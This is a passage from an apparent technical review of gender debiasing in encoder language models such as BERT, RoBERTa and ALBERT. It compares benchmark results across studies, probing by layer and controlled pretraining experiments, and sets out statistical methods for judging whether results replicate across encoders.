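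That may explain why the ranking on ALBERT is nearly the reverse of that on BERT. Augmentation and dropout score furthest from 50 on BERT but closest to it on ALBERT. It only makes sense to rank debiasing methods on an encoder that shows a clear bias on the benchmark before debiasing. A replication should report the signed score, the distance from 50 and the number of examples.

### What extra pretraining costs ALBERT

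On StereoSet, augmentation seems to work best on ALBERT, where it lowers the stereotype score by 4.1 points, compared with 1.9 on RoBERTa and 0.7 on BERT. But it also lowers ALBERT's language-modelling score by 12.7 points, from 89.77 to 77.11, while BERT's falls by 1.1 points and RoBERTa's by 0.1.

The swapped words are probably not the cause. ALBERT also loses 12.7 points with dropout, which Meade and colleagues applied without swapping any words. It loses 10.7 with augmentation for race and 13.9 with augmentation for religion. All of these treatments involve additional pretraining. The comparison has no control with the same number of steps on ordinary text and with ordinary dropout, which would show whether the additional pretraining causes the loss.

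This fits the hypothesis that ALBERT's shared weights make it easier to damage, but doesn't confirm it, because 2,000 steps with these settings may be a poor choice for ALBERT.

A worse language model can look less biased, because random answers pull the stereotype score towards 50. One can estimate how much of the improvement this explains. If augmentation only made the encoder answer some examples at random, its language-modelling score and stereotype score would both move the same fraction of the way to 50.

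After augmentation, ALBERT's language-modelling score falls from 89.77 to an average of 78.30 over three random seeds. Its margin above 50 shrinks from 39.77 points to 28.30, which is 71% of the original. If the stereotype score's margin above 50 shrank by the same proportion, that score would fall from 59.93 to 57.07, close to the measured average of 56.86.

| | Stereotype score before | Expected from random answers alone | Actual score after augmentation (standard deviation) |
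|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 | 59.99 | 59.45 (0.16) |
| ALBERT | 59.93 | 57.07 | 56.86 (1.39) |
| RoBERTa | 66.32 | 66.28 | 63.99 (0.41) |

Damage to the language model can therefore account for nearly all of ALBERT's improvement but almost none of RoBERTa's. This calculation is rough because the language-modelling score covers the whole test set, not just the gender examples. Augmentation works best on ALBERT according to the raw scores, but it works best on RoBERTa after correcting for this damage.

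Fine-tuning reversed most of the harm from debiasing. When Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the debiased encoders on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, the augmented ALBERT averaged only 1.0 point below the original. With dropout, however, ALBERT lost 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 for BERT and 2.1 for RoBERTa. Most of ALBERT's loss came from CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its score there fell from 55.5 to 12.4. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label scores zero on CoLA, so one or more of the three fine-tuning runs may have failed completely.

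### Compression layer by layer

The benchmarks used so far compare vectors or word predictions. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar instead measured compression on Bias in Bios at every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and the JINA encoder. They also tested ALBERT and a smaller JINA model, and say the results were similar but don't show them.

In all the encoders, compression falls from the early layers onwards until it is clearly below that of an untrained copy, usually near the end of the network. It then rises steeply and is highest in the last layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar interpret this as the encoder first suppressing gender and later reconstructing it.

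"Reconstructs" is misleading if it suggests that gender information disappears in the middle layers. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the previous layer, so any information in the last layer must have been in the middle ones too. It may have been in the vectors of other tokens, or in a form that the probe couldn't easily use. The last layers of a pretrained encoder have to predict hidden words, including pronouns, which could be why gender becomes easy to extract there.

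Because these encoders share this pattern, a replication of a probing study on any of them can reasonably start with the last layer. The pattern may not extend to every encoder, since DeBERTaV3's lower layers often revealed more about a text's author than its higher layers did.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then debiased BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. Besides augmentation and dropout, they tried a projection method and ADELE, which trains small added modules on gender-swapped text and leaves the rest of the encoder alone. On BERT-large, they compared applying augmentation and dropout throughout pretraining with applying them afterwards. These are the final-layer values that they report, with the equivalent number of bits per label added:

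| Encoder | Debiasing | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| BERT-large | Augmentation during pretraining | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| BERT-large | Augmentation afterwards | 20.34 | 0.049 |
| BERT-base | None | 23.47 | 0.043 |
| BERT-base | Dropout afterwards | 24.63 | 0.041 |

They conclude that augmentation during pretraining is the most effective method and that methods applied afterwards do little. This ranking is plausible, but the effects look much smaller in bits. Augmentation during pretraining nearly halves compression but adds only 0.04 bits per label. At the resulting 0.083 bits, the probe still gives the correct gender a probability of about 94% on average. By comparison, scrubbing the fine-tuning data added 0.35 bits in the RoBERTa study by Orgad and colleagues.

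The increase for dropout on BERT-base is 0.002 bits, which is too small to show that dropout makes gender easier to extract. The model trained on swapped text throughout pretraining must come from a different pretraining run than the original BERT-large, so the random seed may explain part of the difference between them.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested debiasing during pretraining only on BERT-large, so their main recommendation, to intervene during pretraining, is based on results from a single encoder.

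### Does RoBERTa's architecture hold less gender information?

RoBERTa-base had lower compression than the BERT models throughout. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer from this that RoBERTa's architecture inherently encodes less gender information. That explanation can't be right as stated, because BERT and RoBERTa have practically the same architecture. The difference must come from the training data, the tokenizer, the training objective, the length of training or chance. Telling these apart would require comparing models that differ in only one of these training choices.

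Zakizadeh and Pilehvar add that RoBERTa also looks less biased on intrinsic benchmarks. Their scores do show this, but those of Meade and colleagues show the opposite:

| Study | Benchmark | Best score | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | More biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and colleagues | SEAT | 0 | 0.620 | 0.940 | RoBERTa |
| Meade and colleagues | StereoSet, stereotype score | 50 | 60.28 | 66.32 | RoBERTa |
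| Meade and colleagues | CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.25 | 60.15 | RoBERTa |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | StereoSet, ICAT | 100 | 62.02 | 66.50 | BERT |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 58.02 | 54.96 | BERT |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | DiFair, gender neutrality | 100 | 63.91 | 73.38 | BERT |

ICAT is StereoSet's combined score. It multiplies the language-modelling score by a factor that is 1 when the stereotype score *s* is exactly 50 and falls to 0 as *s* approaches 0 or 100:

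$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LM score} \times \frac{\min(s,\, 100 - s)}{50}$$

Two studies disagree about whether BERT-base or RoBERTa-base is more biased, even before any debiasing. Using a different score doesn't explain the disagreement on StereoSet, because RoBERTa is still more biased when the results of Meade and colleagues are converted to ICAT (59.9, compared with 66.9 for BERT). On CrowS-Pairs, the scoring rule may explain it, since Meade and colleagues replaced the original rule with one that compares the probabilities of only the words that differ between the two sentences.

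They also disagree about the effect of debiasing. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar find that augmentation raises BERT's ICAT score by 11.0 points and lowers RoBERTa's by 2.9, while Meade and colleagues find that it raises RoBERTa's by 3.3 points and BERT's by only 0.2. The effect of the same kind of debiasing on the same encoder can therefore change sign between studies, so a change of sign between two encoders isn't necessarily due to the encoders.

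Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested four methods on both base models using three benchmarks, which gives 12 comparisons between BERT and RoBERTa. The effect has the same sign on both models in eight of them. All four methods bring CrowS-Pairs scores closer to 50 on both models, but the signs agree in only half of the StereoSet and DiFair comparisons. ADELE transfers worst, improving BERT on all three benchmarks but RoBERTa on only one.

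Their claim that larger models hold more gender information is no better supported. Final-layer compression is slightly lower for BERT-large (23.08) than for BERT-base (23.47). BERT-large does show more compression in its first layers, but its vectors are wider, which can by itself make a probe's task easier.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar write that the benchmarks also support the claim, but BERT-large is more biased than BERT-base only on DiFair. It is less biased on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

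### Newer studies: which encoders they cover

*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* measures bias with a score called MALoR, which uses 51 sentence templates and 60 occupations. For each occupation, it averages the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "he" and "she" across the templates. It then drops the sign and averages over the occupations. A score of 1 means one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other.

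| Encoder | "He" and "she" | "His" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT-base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT-large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

RoBERTa-base is more biased than BERT-base with "he" and "she" but much less biased with "his" and "her". ALBERT-base has the second-lowest score with "he" and "she" and the highest with "his" and "her". With "he" and "she", BERT-large is more biased than BERT-base, but the large versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT are less biased than their base versions.

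The study then continued pretraining on gender-swapped news sentences. This lowered the "he" and "she" score from 1.27 to 0.08 on BERT-base and from 1.98 to 0.15 on BERT-large, and also lowered it on DistilBERT. The reductions are large partly because the training sentences mention the same 60 occupations as the test.

RoBERTa and ALBERT weren't debiased this way because, according to the paper, their tokenizers split many of the occupations and names into pieces. This is a good reason to leave out the test with names, which needs each name to be a single token, but a weaker reason not to debias the models at all. An encoder can learn from swapped sentences even if its tokenizer splits some of the words, and Meade and colleagues had already trained both models this way. The result covers two sizes of BERT and a smaller model distilled from BERT, so it gives little evidence about whether the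 method would work on a different encoder.

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, cover somewhat more ground, with BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two Llama models. Their method looks for the weights that encode gender and changes them directly:

1. Take a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could" and hide the pronoun.
2. Calculate how training would change the model's weights if the correct answer were "she", and how it would change them if the answer were "he". Subtracting one from the other leaves mostly the changes related to gender.
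3. Train a small network to predict this difference from the changes for the correct pronoun, passing everything through a single number *h*. This number should come to represent gender, with women at one end and men at the other.
4. Use the second half of the network to turn a chosen value of *h* into a change for every weight, multiply it by a step size, and add it to the model.

Drechsel and Herbold chose *h* and the step size by trying 240 combinations on each model and keeping the one that best balanced the probabilities of "he" and "she" without harming the model's other predictions. Tuning each encoder separately makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether settings chosen for BERT would work on RoBERTa.

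The single number separated women from men well on every encoder. Its correlation with the correct label was at least 0.91 on the BERT models and rounded to 1.00 on RoBERTa and DistilBERT. But the training data may favour BERT, because Drechsel and Herbold kept only the 27,031 of 83,772 sentences in which BERT-base predicted the right pronoun for each of 100 test names.

They ranked the methods on StereoSet and SEAT for each model and averaged the ranks, on a scale where higher is better. GRADIEND combined with INLP had the highest gender score, 0.88, followed by INLP alone (0.67), SentenceDebias (0.60), GRADIEND alone (0.46), augmentation (0.44), Self-Debias (0.41) and dropout (0.30). The original models scored lowest, at 0.17.

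This result agrees with the SEAT results of Meade and colleagues, in which INLP does best, SentenceDebias second and dropout worst on BERT and RoBERTa. On SEAT alone, dropout again ranked below the original models. The result doesn't support the view that Self-Debias is the strongest method, at least for gender.

The averaged ranks only partly show what carries over from one encoder to another. A method can have the best average rank even if it makes one of the encoders more biased, and ranks don't show the size of an effect. The averages also don't cover ALBERT, on which the methods behaved most differently in the earlier comparison, or DeBERTa, on which INLP had proved unreliable.

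ALBERT does appear in work by Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. Their method, HEIMAT, uses a model's own predictions to find words for groups of people that it associates with a situation. It then creates prompts that differ only in those words and fine-tunes the model to give similar predictions for all of them. On the gender category of CrowS-Pairs, the results for five encoders were:

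| Encoder | Before | After | Change in distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.01 | 50.00 | −8.01 |
| ALBERT | 57.25 | 54.25 | −3.00 |
| TinyBERT | 50.76 | 48.09 | +1.15 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 57.01 | 52.34 | −4.67 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 47.66 | 47.98 | −0.32 |

HEIMAT lowers the score of all three encoders that start well above 50, but the reduction on BERT is more than twice as large as on ALBERT. CamemBERT follows RoBERTa's design, so its result is some evidence that HEIMAT would work on RoBERTa, although the language and test sentences are different.

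TinyBERT, a small model distilled from BERT, ends up further from 50 than it started, but it had almost no measured gender bias to begin with, and the change amounts to seven sentence pairs. FrALBERT's score changes by about one pair. Neither result is much evidence of whether HEIMAT works on these models.

ALBERT's starting score of 57.25 is harder to explain, because Meade and colleagues reported 48.09 on the same category of the same benchmark. The studies may have used different ALBERT checkpoints or scoring rules. If ALBERT had started at 48.09, the same three-point drop from HEIMAT would have moved it further from 50 and counted as a failure.

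Lan, Wang and colleagues also compare HEIMAT with a dozen other methods on BERT and report that its scores are the best or nearly the best. Many of the competing scores match those of Meade and colleagues exactly, but the StereoSet score for INLP is 67.25 instead of 57.25. This is almost certainly a misprint, and it makes INLP seem to increase BERT's gender bias when it reduced it. They compare HEIMAT's bias scores with those of other methods only on BERT, so its rank on ALBERT is unknown.

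## Finding out why two encoders differ

INLP cut the average SEAT effect for gender by two thirds on BERT but by only an eighth on RoBERTa. The cause could be RoBERTa's larger corpus, its tokenizer, its lack of a next-sentence task, an unusual pretraining seed, or the decision to train 80 gender classifiers on both models. Repeating the experiment on the same two checkpoints can't separate these causes, because the checkpoints differ in several aspects of pretraining at once.

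### Why more public checkpoints don't help much

Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, described 39 public models by 30 factors, including size, tokenizer, corpora and pretraining tasks. They trained a regression to predict the models' scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet from these factors. Size, tokenizer and training objective contributed most to the predictions, and distillation contributed almost nothing.

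The main regression used fewer than 20 of these models, all general-purpose English versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and their close relatives. Among these, every RoBERTa uses BPE, every BERT uses WordPiece and every ALBERT uses SentencePiece. The ALBERTs are also the only ones that share weights between layers and are trained to predict sentence order. The regression therefore can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of anything else that distinguishes the families.

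Even the direction of the effects is unclear. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that BPE models are less biased, but in their table of averages these models have the highest CrowS-Pairs score (58.4, against 54.8 for SentencePiece, where 50 is ideal). They also describe larger models as less biased in their discussion, but the same table gives 59.1 for models above 300 million weights and 54.9 for those below 100 million. The scores cover race, religion and other categories as well as gender. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it would be ideal to train models that differ in only one factor, but consider it too expensive.

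Jentzsch and Turan concluded that the gender bias in their film-review classifiers came from the public checkpoints, not the reviews. This points to pretraining but doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

To find the part responsible, one needs encoders that differ in only one ingredient. In practice, something else usually changes too:

| Suspected cause | Encoders to compare | What often changes as well |
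|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Different networks, same text, tokenizer and objective | Number of passes over the text |
| Objective | Same network and text, different prediction task | Which tokens can attend to which |
| Text | Same recipe, different corpora | Size of the corpus |
| Size | Same recipe at several depths and widths | Learning rate, amount of text |

Each version also needs several pretraining seeds, since even copies of the same model can differ widely in bias.

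Debiasing results should be compared by how much the method reduces bias. If a method lowers a bias score from 0.6 to 0.3 on one architecture and from 0.4 to 0.1 on another, architecture affects how biased the encoder is but not how well the method works. Most of the controlled studies below measure only the level of bias, so they can explain why two encoders differ in bias before debiasing, but not why a method works on only one of them.

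### Same text, different designs

Antoun and colleagues trained a French ModernBERT on the 275 billion tokens that had already served to train a French DeBERTaV3 and a French RoBERTa. They trained a second ModernBERT on a larger corpus that they had filtered for quality. The table shows the scores for recognizing names, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Design | Text | Names (F1) | Questions (F1) | Inference (accuracy) |
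|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Shared | 91.99 | 80.39 | 81.75 |
| DeBERTaV3 | Shared | 93.40 | 83.04 | 84.82 |
| ModernBERT | Shared | 92.03 | 81.34 | 83.28 |
| ModernBERT | Filtered | 91.80 | 81.11 | 83.66 |

The DeBERTaV3 model scored higher than ModernBERT on every task, although it made only one pass through the training text and ModernBERT made three. Changing the training text changed ModernBERT's scores by less than half a point here, so the design mattered more than the corpus. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DeBERTa's attention mechanism, because the DeBERTaV3 model also learned by detecting replaced tokens, while ModernBERT learned by predicting masked ones.

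Antoun and colleagues didn't measure bias, but anyone could probe these models for gender. If compression differed between the English RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 but not between the French versions, differences in the English models' training text would be a likely cause. If it differed in French as well, training text alone couldn't explain the gap. Comparing the two ModernBERTs would show roughly how much changing only the corpus affects compression.

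French is an awkward language for this, however, because the word for an occupation can reveal gender even without a pronoun. "Infirmière", for example, means a female nurse. Meade and colleagues warn that many debiasing methods can't easily be extended to such languages. An English version would be more useful but would take a lot of compute. The French ModernBERT took 1,300 GPU-hours to train and the DeBERTaV3 model about 2,700. Each design also has only one pretraining run, so chance could still explain a difference.

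### Same text, different objective

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, a suite of paired encoders and decoders in six sizes. A decoder reads from left to right and learns to predict the next token, as GPT models do. The two models in each pair have the same layers, training text and settings, but differ in their training objective and in whether a token can attend to later tokens.

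In a case study of gender bias, Weller and colleagues had each model predict the pronoun in Winogender's "gotcha" sentences, where the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Half of the sentences have a male pronoun and half a female one. Encoders predicted neutral pronouns such as "they" more often than decoders did. Both kinds of model predicted male pronouns more often than female ones, and this tendency was slightly stronger in decoders. Larger decoders predicted female pronouns more often, while encoders showed no consistent trend with size.

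The study shows these pronoun shares only in a graph, but it gives exact accuracies for the benchmark's normal task, deciding whom the pronoun refers to:

| Weights | Encoder, all sentences | Decoder, all sentences | Encoder, gotcha | Decoder, gotcha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 50.6% | 51.1% | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| 32 million | 53.2% | 50.8% | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 68 million | 56.1% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 52.9% |
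| 150 million | 57.5% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 52.9% |
| 400 million | 70.3% | 55.3% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| 1 billion | 68.2% | 56.7% | 65.8% | 52.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so only the two largest encoders are clearly good at the task. The published values imply that the largest encoder scored 67.5% on sentences that fit the stereotype, 1.7 points above its gotcha score. The gap for the largest decoder is 7.9 points. With a standard error of about 4.5 points, neither gap is significant.

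The pronoun shares don't measure stereotyping either. A model that used "he" for every surgeon and "she" for every nurse could produce an even split. Weller and colleagues also scored the two kinds of model differently. They had encoders fill a gap, but for decoders they compared the probabilities of whole sentences. And the largest models were trained on only a third as much text as the others, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. So the result shows that the training setup affects pronoun choice, but it provides little evidence about whether two encoders would respond differently to debiasing.

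The six Ettin encoders are more useful than the pairs for that question. The one with 150 million weights has nearly the same design as ModernBERT-base but was trained on different, publicly available text. Probing both for gender would give a rough idea of how much the text matters.

### Size

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, compared several sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5. They first had RoBERTa and T5 fill in the pronoun in sentences such as "___ worked as a nurse". The larger versions leaned more strongly towards the stereotypical pronoun. (A software problem kept DeBERTa out of this test.)

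On Winogender, the larger models seemed less biased. Tal and colleagues count a gender error when a model's answer changes because the pronoun's gender changed, and larger models made fewer of these. But they made fewer errors of every kind, and gender errors made up a larger share of those that remained:

| | DeBERTa base | DeBERTa large | DeBERTa xlarge | RoBERTa base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
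| Gender errors as a share of all errors | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Stereotypical errors as a share of all errors | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them gender errors, and a larger one makes 50, 16 of them gender errors. The larger model treats women and men more alike, but gender errors make up a larger share of its mistakes (32% rather than 20%). Whether size increases bias therefore depends on whether bias is measured by the number of gender errors or by their share of all errors.

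The base versions of DeBERTa and RoBERTa differ by 0.03 in the first row, while DeBERTa's base and large versions differ by 0.12. Someone who compared RoBERTa-base with DeBERTa-large could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of architecture. Each size has only one checkpoint, but the share of stereotypical errors grows with size in all three families, so chance is a less likely explanation.

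### Distillation

DistilBERT is a six-layer model trained to reproduce the predictions of the 12-layer BERT. In *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned both models on two subsets of Bias in Bios. One had equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, and the other was the same size but kept the original imbalance.

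DistilBERT was about as biased as BERT for most occupations. Where the imbalance was greatest, it was equally biased or less so. Leteno and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether distillation increases or reduces bias. Comparing DistilBERT with BERT can't separate the effect of learning from another model from the effect of having fewer layers. Separating them would require a six-layer BERT trained in the ordinary way.

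Their study also offers evidence on whether debiasing is superficial. Balancing the data reduced the average gap between women and men from 0.42 to 0.13. But in both BERT and DistilBERT, the attention weights and internal vectors of models fine-tuned on balanced and unbalanced data differed barely more than those of two models fine-tuned on the same kind of data. This fits the finding on RoBERTa that subsampling lowers bias without making gender much harder to extract. The comparison averages over many dimensions, though, so it could miss a change along a single gender direction.

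### Same recipe, different text

The best evidence about a single factor concerns the pretraining text. Sellam and colleagues trained copies of BERT on gender-swapped text, and these were less biased than the ordinary copies. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared one BERT-large trained this way with the original and found that the training had nearly halved compression.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, greatly reduced the compute needed for such experiments by using a small BERT-like encoder trained on about 100 million words. Training it takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They trained every version for the same number of steps, so a larger corpus didn't mean longer training.

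Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences enlarged the corpus by 59% and clearly reduced bias. Adding the same number of random duplicates reduced it only slightly, so repetition alone doesn't explain the effect. The results hardly changed across four seeds. Deleting all toxic sentences also reduced bias more than deleting the same number of harmless ones. But the bias score combines CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, so it doesn't measure gender bias alone.

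Qian, Ross and colleagues (*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, 2022) used a language model to change the gender, race or age of people mentioned in a corpus. The encoder they pretrained on this text was fairer and did no worse on other tasks. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on their small encoder, changing only gender and race, and again found less bias.

All of these experiments used deliberately edited text, so they don't show that ordinary differences between corpora, such as RoBERTa's larger share of news, affect gender bias. In the generative models that Yahia and colleagues tested, changing the data mixture affected gender scores on StereoSet only slightly more than changing the seed did.

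### How different recipes respond to debiasing

Trhlik and colleagues also debiased three already trained encoders with methods such as INLP, SentenceDebias, dropout and gender swapping. One was BERT. The other two shared a newer design with DeBERTa-style attention, but one had been trained for 20 passes over its small corpus and the other for 1,500. INLP for gender reduced bias in all three. It also improved the language ability of the encoder trained for 1,500 passes but damaged that of the one trained for 20.

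To summarize how similarly two encoders responded, they used canonical correlation. This method looks for the weighted mix of bias and performance changes in one encoder that best matches such a mix in the other:

| Encoders | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT and the encoder with 20 passes | 0.981 |
| BERT and the encoder with 1,500 passes | 0.796 |
| The encoders with 20 and 1,500 passes | 0.772 |

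Because the method searches for the best match, it gives high values even for unrelated data. The comparison seems to cover about eight debiasing runs per encoder. With so few runs, two unrelated encoders would reach 0.68 on average and exceed 0.796 more than a quarter of the time, assuming normally distributed changes. Only the first value is therefore strong evidence of similarity, and it doesn't show that the reductions in bias were equally large.

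The correlation is lowest between the two encoders with the same design. Length of training may therefore affect how an encoder responds to debiasing, but the differences between the correlations could also be due to chance.

### Settings chosen for the first encoder

A method can also fail on a second encoder because its settings suit only the first. When Weller and colleagues fine-tuned models for document search, DeBERTa-v2 failed to learn at every learning rate they tried from 0.0001 to 0.0007. It worked only after they lowered the rate to 0.00001 and lengthened the warm-up, the initial phase in which the rate rises, from 5% to 20% of training. A debiasing study that copied one of the original rates would have compared a working model with one that had failed to learn, and such a model can look misleadingly fair.

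Debiasing methods also have settings, which may suit one encoder better than another. Meade and colleagues trained 80 INLP classifiers on every encoder, which may have been too few for RoBERTa. Borrowed settings may also explain why INLP failed on tweets with DeBERTa. The same dropout rate is a larger change for an encoder pretrained without dropout. Drechsel and Herbold avoided such problems by trying 240 combinations of settings on each model.

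A good replication reports results with both copied settings and settings tuned for each encoder. The copied settings show whether someone can reuse a method as it stands, and the tuned ones show whether it can work on that encoder at all. The replication should try a range of settings on each encoder and plot bias against accuracy. If the two curves overlap, the original difference came from the settings. If one encoder remains more biased at every level of accuracy, more tuning of those settings probably won't help.

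Both encoders should get the same number of trials, and the choice between them should be based on validation data. Otherwise, the best of 240 trials on one encoder may beat the best of five on the other by luck alone.

### Which causes have evidence behind them

| Possible cause | Evidence concerning gender | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Bias correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7 in copies of BERT | Shown |
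| Pretraining text | Gender-swapped text lowers bias and compression | Shown for edited text, only proposed for ordinary differences between corpora |
| Size | Stereotypical errors take up a larger share in larger models | Likely, but with one checkpoint per size |
| Objective | Encoders choose neutral pronouns more often than decoders | Suggestive, since attention and scoring also differ |
| Distillation | DistilBERT is about as biased as BERT | Conflicting results |
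| Tokenizer | Bias scores differ between model families | Proposed |
| Architecture | No controlled comparison in these studies | Proposed |
| Copied settings | Wrong settings can stop a model from learning | Shown for accuracy, suspected for INLP on DeBERTa |

For compression, the main measure in the RoBERTa study, there is evidence of this kind only about the effect of the pretraining text, and it comes from single pretraining runs.

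### What to check first

If a result fails to carry over, it makes sense to rule out the cheap explanations before training anything from scratch:

1. **Check the measure and its baseline.** Make sure that the second encoder was clearly biased before debiasing, and compare its compression with that of an untrained copy. Then check whether debiasing damaged the model, preferably in more than one way. In the tests by Meade and colleagues, Self-Debias lowered BERT's language-modelling score on StereoSet by only 0.08 points. But its pseudo-perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts words less well, rose from 4.47 to 5.49.
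2. **Re-tune.** Find a learning rate at which the undebiased encoder learns the task, then try several strengths of the debiasing method.
3. **Add seeds.** Start with fine-tuning seeds, which are cheap, and use separately pretrained copies where they exist. Then test whether the two reductions in bias differ significantly from each other.
4. **Vary one ingredient.** If the difference survives, compare encoders that share everything except the suspected cause. Pretraining text is a good place to start, because it has the strongest evidence behind it and small encoders make the experiment affordable. Trhlik and colleagues recommend such encoders only for exploration, so any cause found this way still needs confirmation on a full-sized model.

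## What repetition on several encoders allows one to claim

Orgad and colleagues repeated their RoBERTa experiment on DeBERTa to verify that their results are "not model specific and hold more broadly". The second claim needs more evidence than the first. A result that appears on a second encoder isn't specific to RoBERTa, but whether it holds broadly depends on encoders that nobody has tested. Someone who proposes a debiasing method may go further and claim that it works on any model.

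| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The result isn't a quirk of one checkpoint | A clear effect on at least one other checkpoint | No effect on other checkpoints |
| The result holds for encoders in general | Effects on many different encoders, with an estimate of how much they vary | Effects whose sign or size changes a lot between encoders |
| The method works on any model | No number of successes is enough | One well-run failure |

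If a debiasing result holds on a separately pretrained copy of the same encoder, that is enough to rule out a quirk of one checkpoint. Success on a different encoder also rules out a quirk of the first encoder's recipe.

Success on several encoders puts an upper bound, at a given confidence level, on how often a method fails, but it can't prove that the method works on every model. If a method worked on all *n* encoders picked at random from some population, then with 95% confidence it fails on at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) of that population. This bound is 78% after two successes and 45% after five, and it takes 59 successes to bring it below 5%.

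### Counting signs

Suppose debiasing were equally likely to raise or lower the measured bias on any encoder. Both of two encoders would then show the predicted reduction a quarter of the time, and all of five would show it about 3% of the time (1/32). At the usual 5% threshold, agreement in sign alone therefore requires at least five encoders to be significant.

This assumes that the prediction came before all the experiments. Often it comes from the result on the first encoder, as the prediction for DeBERTa came from RoBERTa. Then only the second result tests the prediction, and it would agree by chance half the time. Leaving out failures makes chance agreement even more likely. If researchers try five encoders and report only those on which the method worked, they will have at least two successes to report 81% of the time, even if the signs are random.

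The sign of an effect doesn't show how strong the evidence is on each encoder. If debiasing lowers bias on RoBERTa and DeBERTa with p = 0.001 each time, we can be confident about those two checkpoints, but we still have only two data points for a claim about encoders in general.

### Why encoders are not independent

The sign calculation treats results on different encoders as independent coin tosses, but most of the encoders are related. RoBERTa and the original DeBERTa share a vocabulary and much of their training text. DistilBERT was trained on BERT's predictions. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* covers seven checkpoints, all of them versions or close descendants of BERT.

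If something five encoders share, such as a corpus, determined the sign of the effect for all of them half the time, and their signs were otherwise random, all five would show the predicted reduction 27% of the time. This compares with 3% if their signs were always random and independent.

When a debiasing result is repeated on several encoders, shared training text may matter more than shared architecture. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that pretraining data substantially influenced the intrinsic bias of CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, while differences in architecture had no statistically significant effect. If text encoders behave similarly, repeating a result on two encoders with different architectures but the same training text is a weaker test than the difference in architecture suggests.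 However, the study measured how biased the models were, not how they responded to debiasing.

### On how many encoders does the effect hold?

Researchers often run a significance test on each encoder and count the encoders with p below 0.05. This count tends to be too high because, with five independent tests and no real effect on any encoder, at least one test is significant 23% of the time.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend the partial conjunction test instead. They apply it to algorithms compared on several datasets, but it works in the same way for a debiasing method tried on several encoders. It tests whether the effect is real on at least *u* of *N* encoders. One sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

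$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\, p_{(u)}$$

where *p*₍ᵤ₎ is the *u*th smallest. To see why, suppose that the effect were real on only *u* − 1 encoders. The other *N* − *u* + 1 p-values would be products of chance, and at least one of them would have to be among the *u* smallest. The multiplication allows for the fact that there were *N* − *u* + 1 opportunities for a low value.

Here is an example with invented p-values for five encoders:

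| *u* | Encoder | p-value | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoBERTa | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | BERT | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 | DeBERTa | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| 4 | ALBERT | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| 5 | ModernBERT | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

One reads down the last column until a result exceeds 0.05, which happens in the fourth row. The method therefore works on at least three of the five encoders, although four of the p-values are below 0.05. The related Holm procedure identifies these three as RoBERTa, BERT and DeBERTa.

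Dror and colleagues also describe a version based on Fisher's method, which multiplies p-values together. This version is often more powerful, and in this example it would raise the count to four. But it requires independent tests, and experiments on different encoders normally use the same test set. If an unusual sample of biographies makes debiasing look good on RoBERTa, it will probably do the same on BERT.

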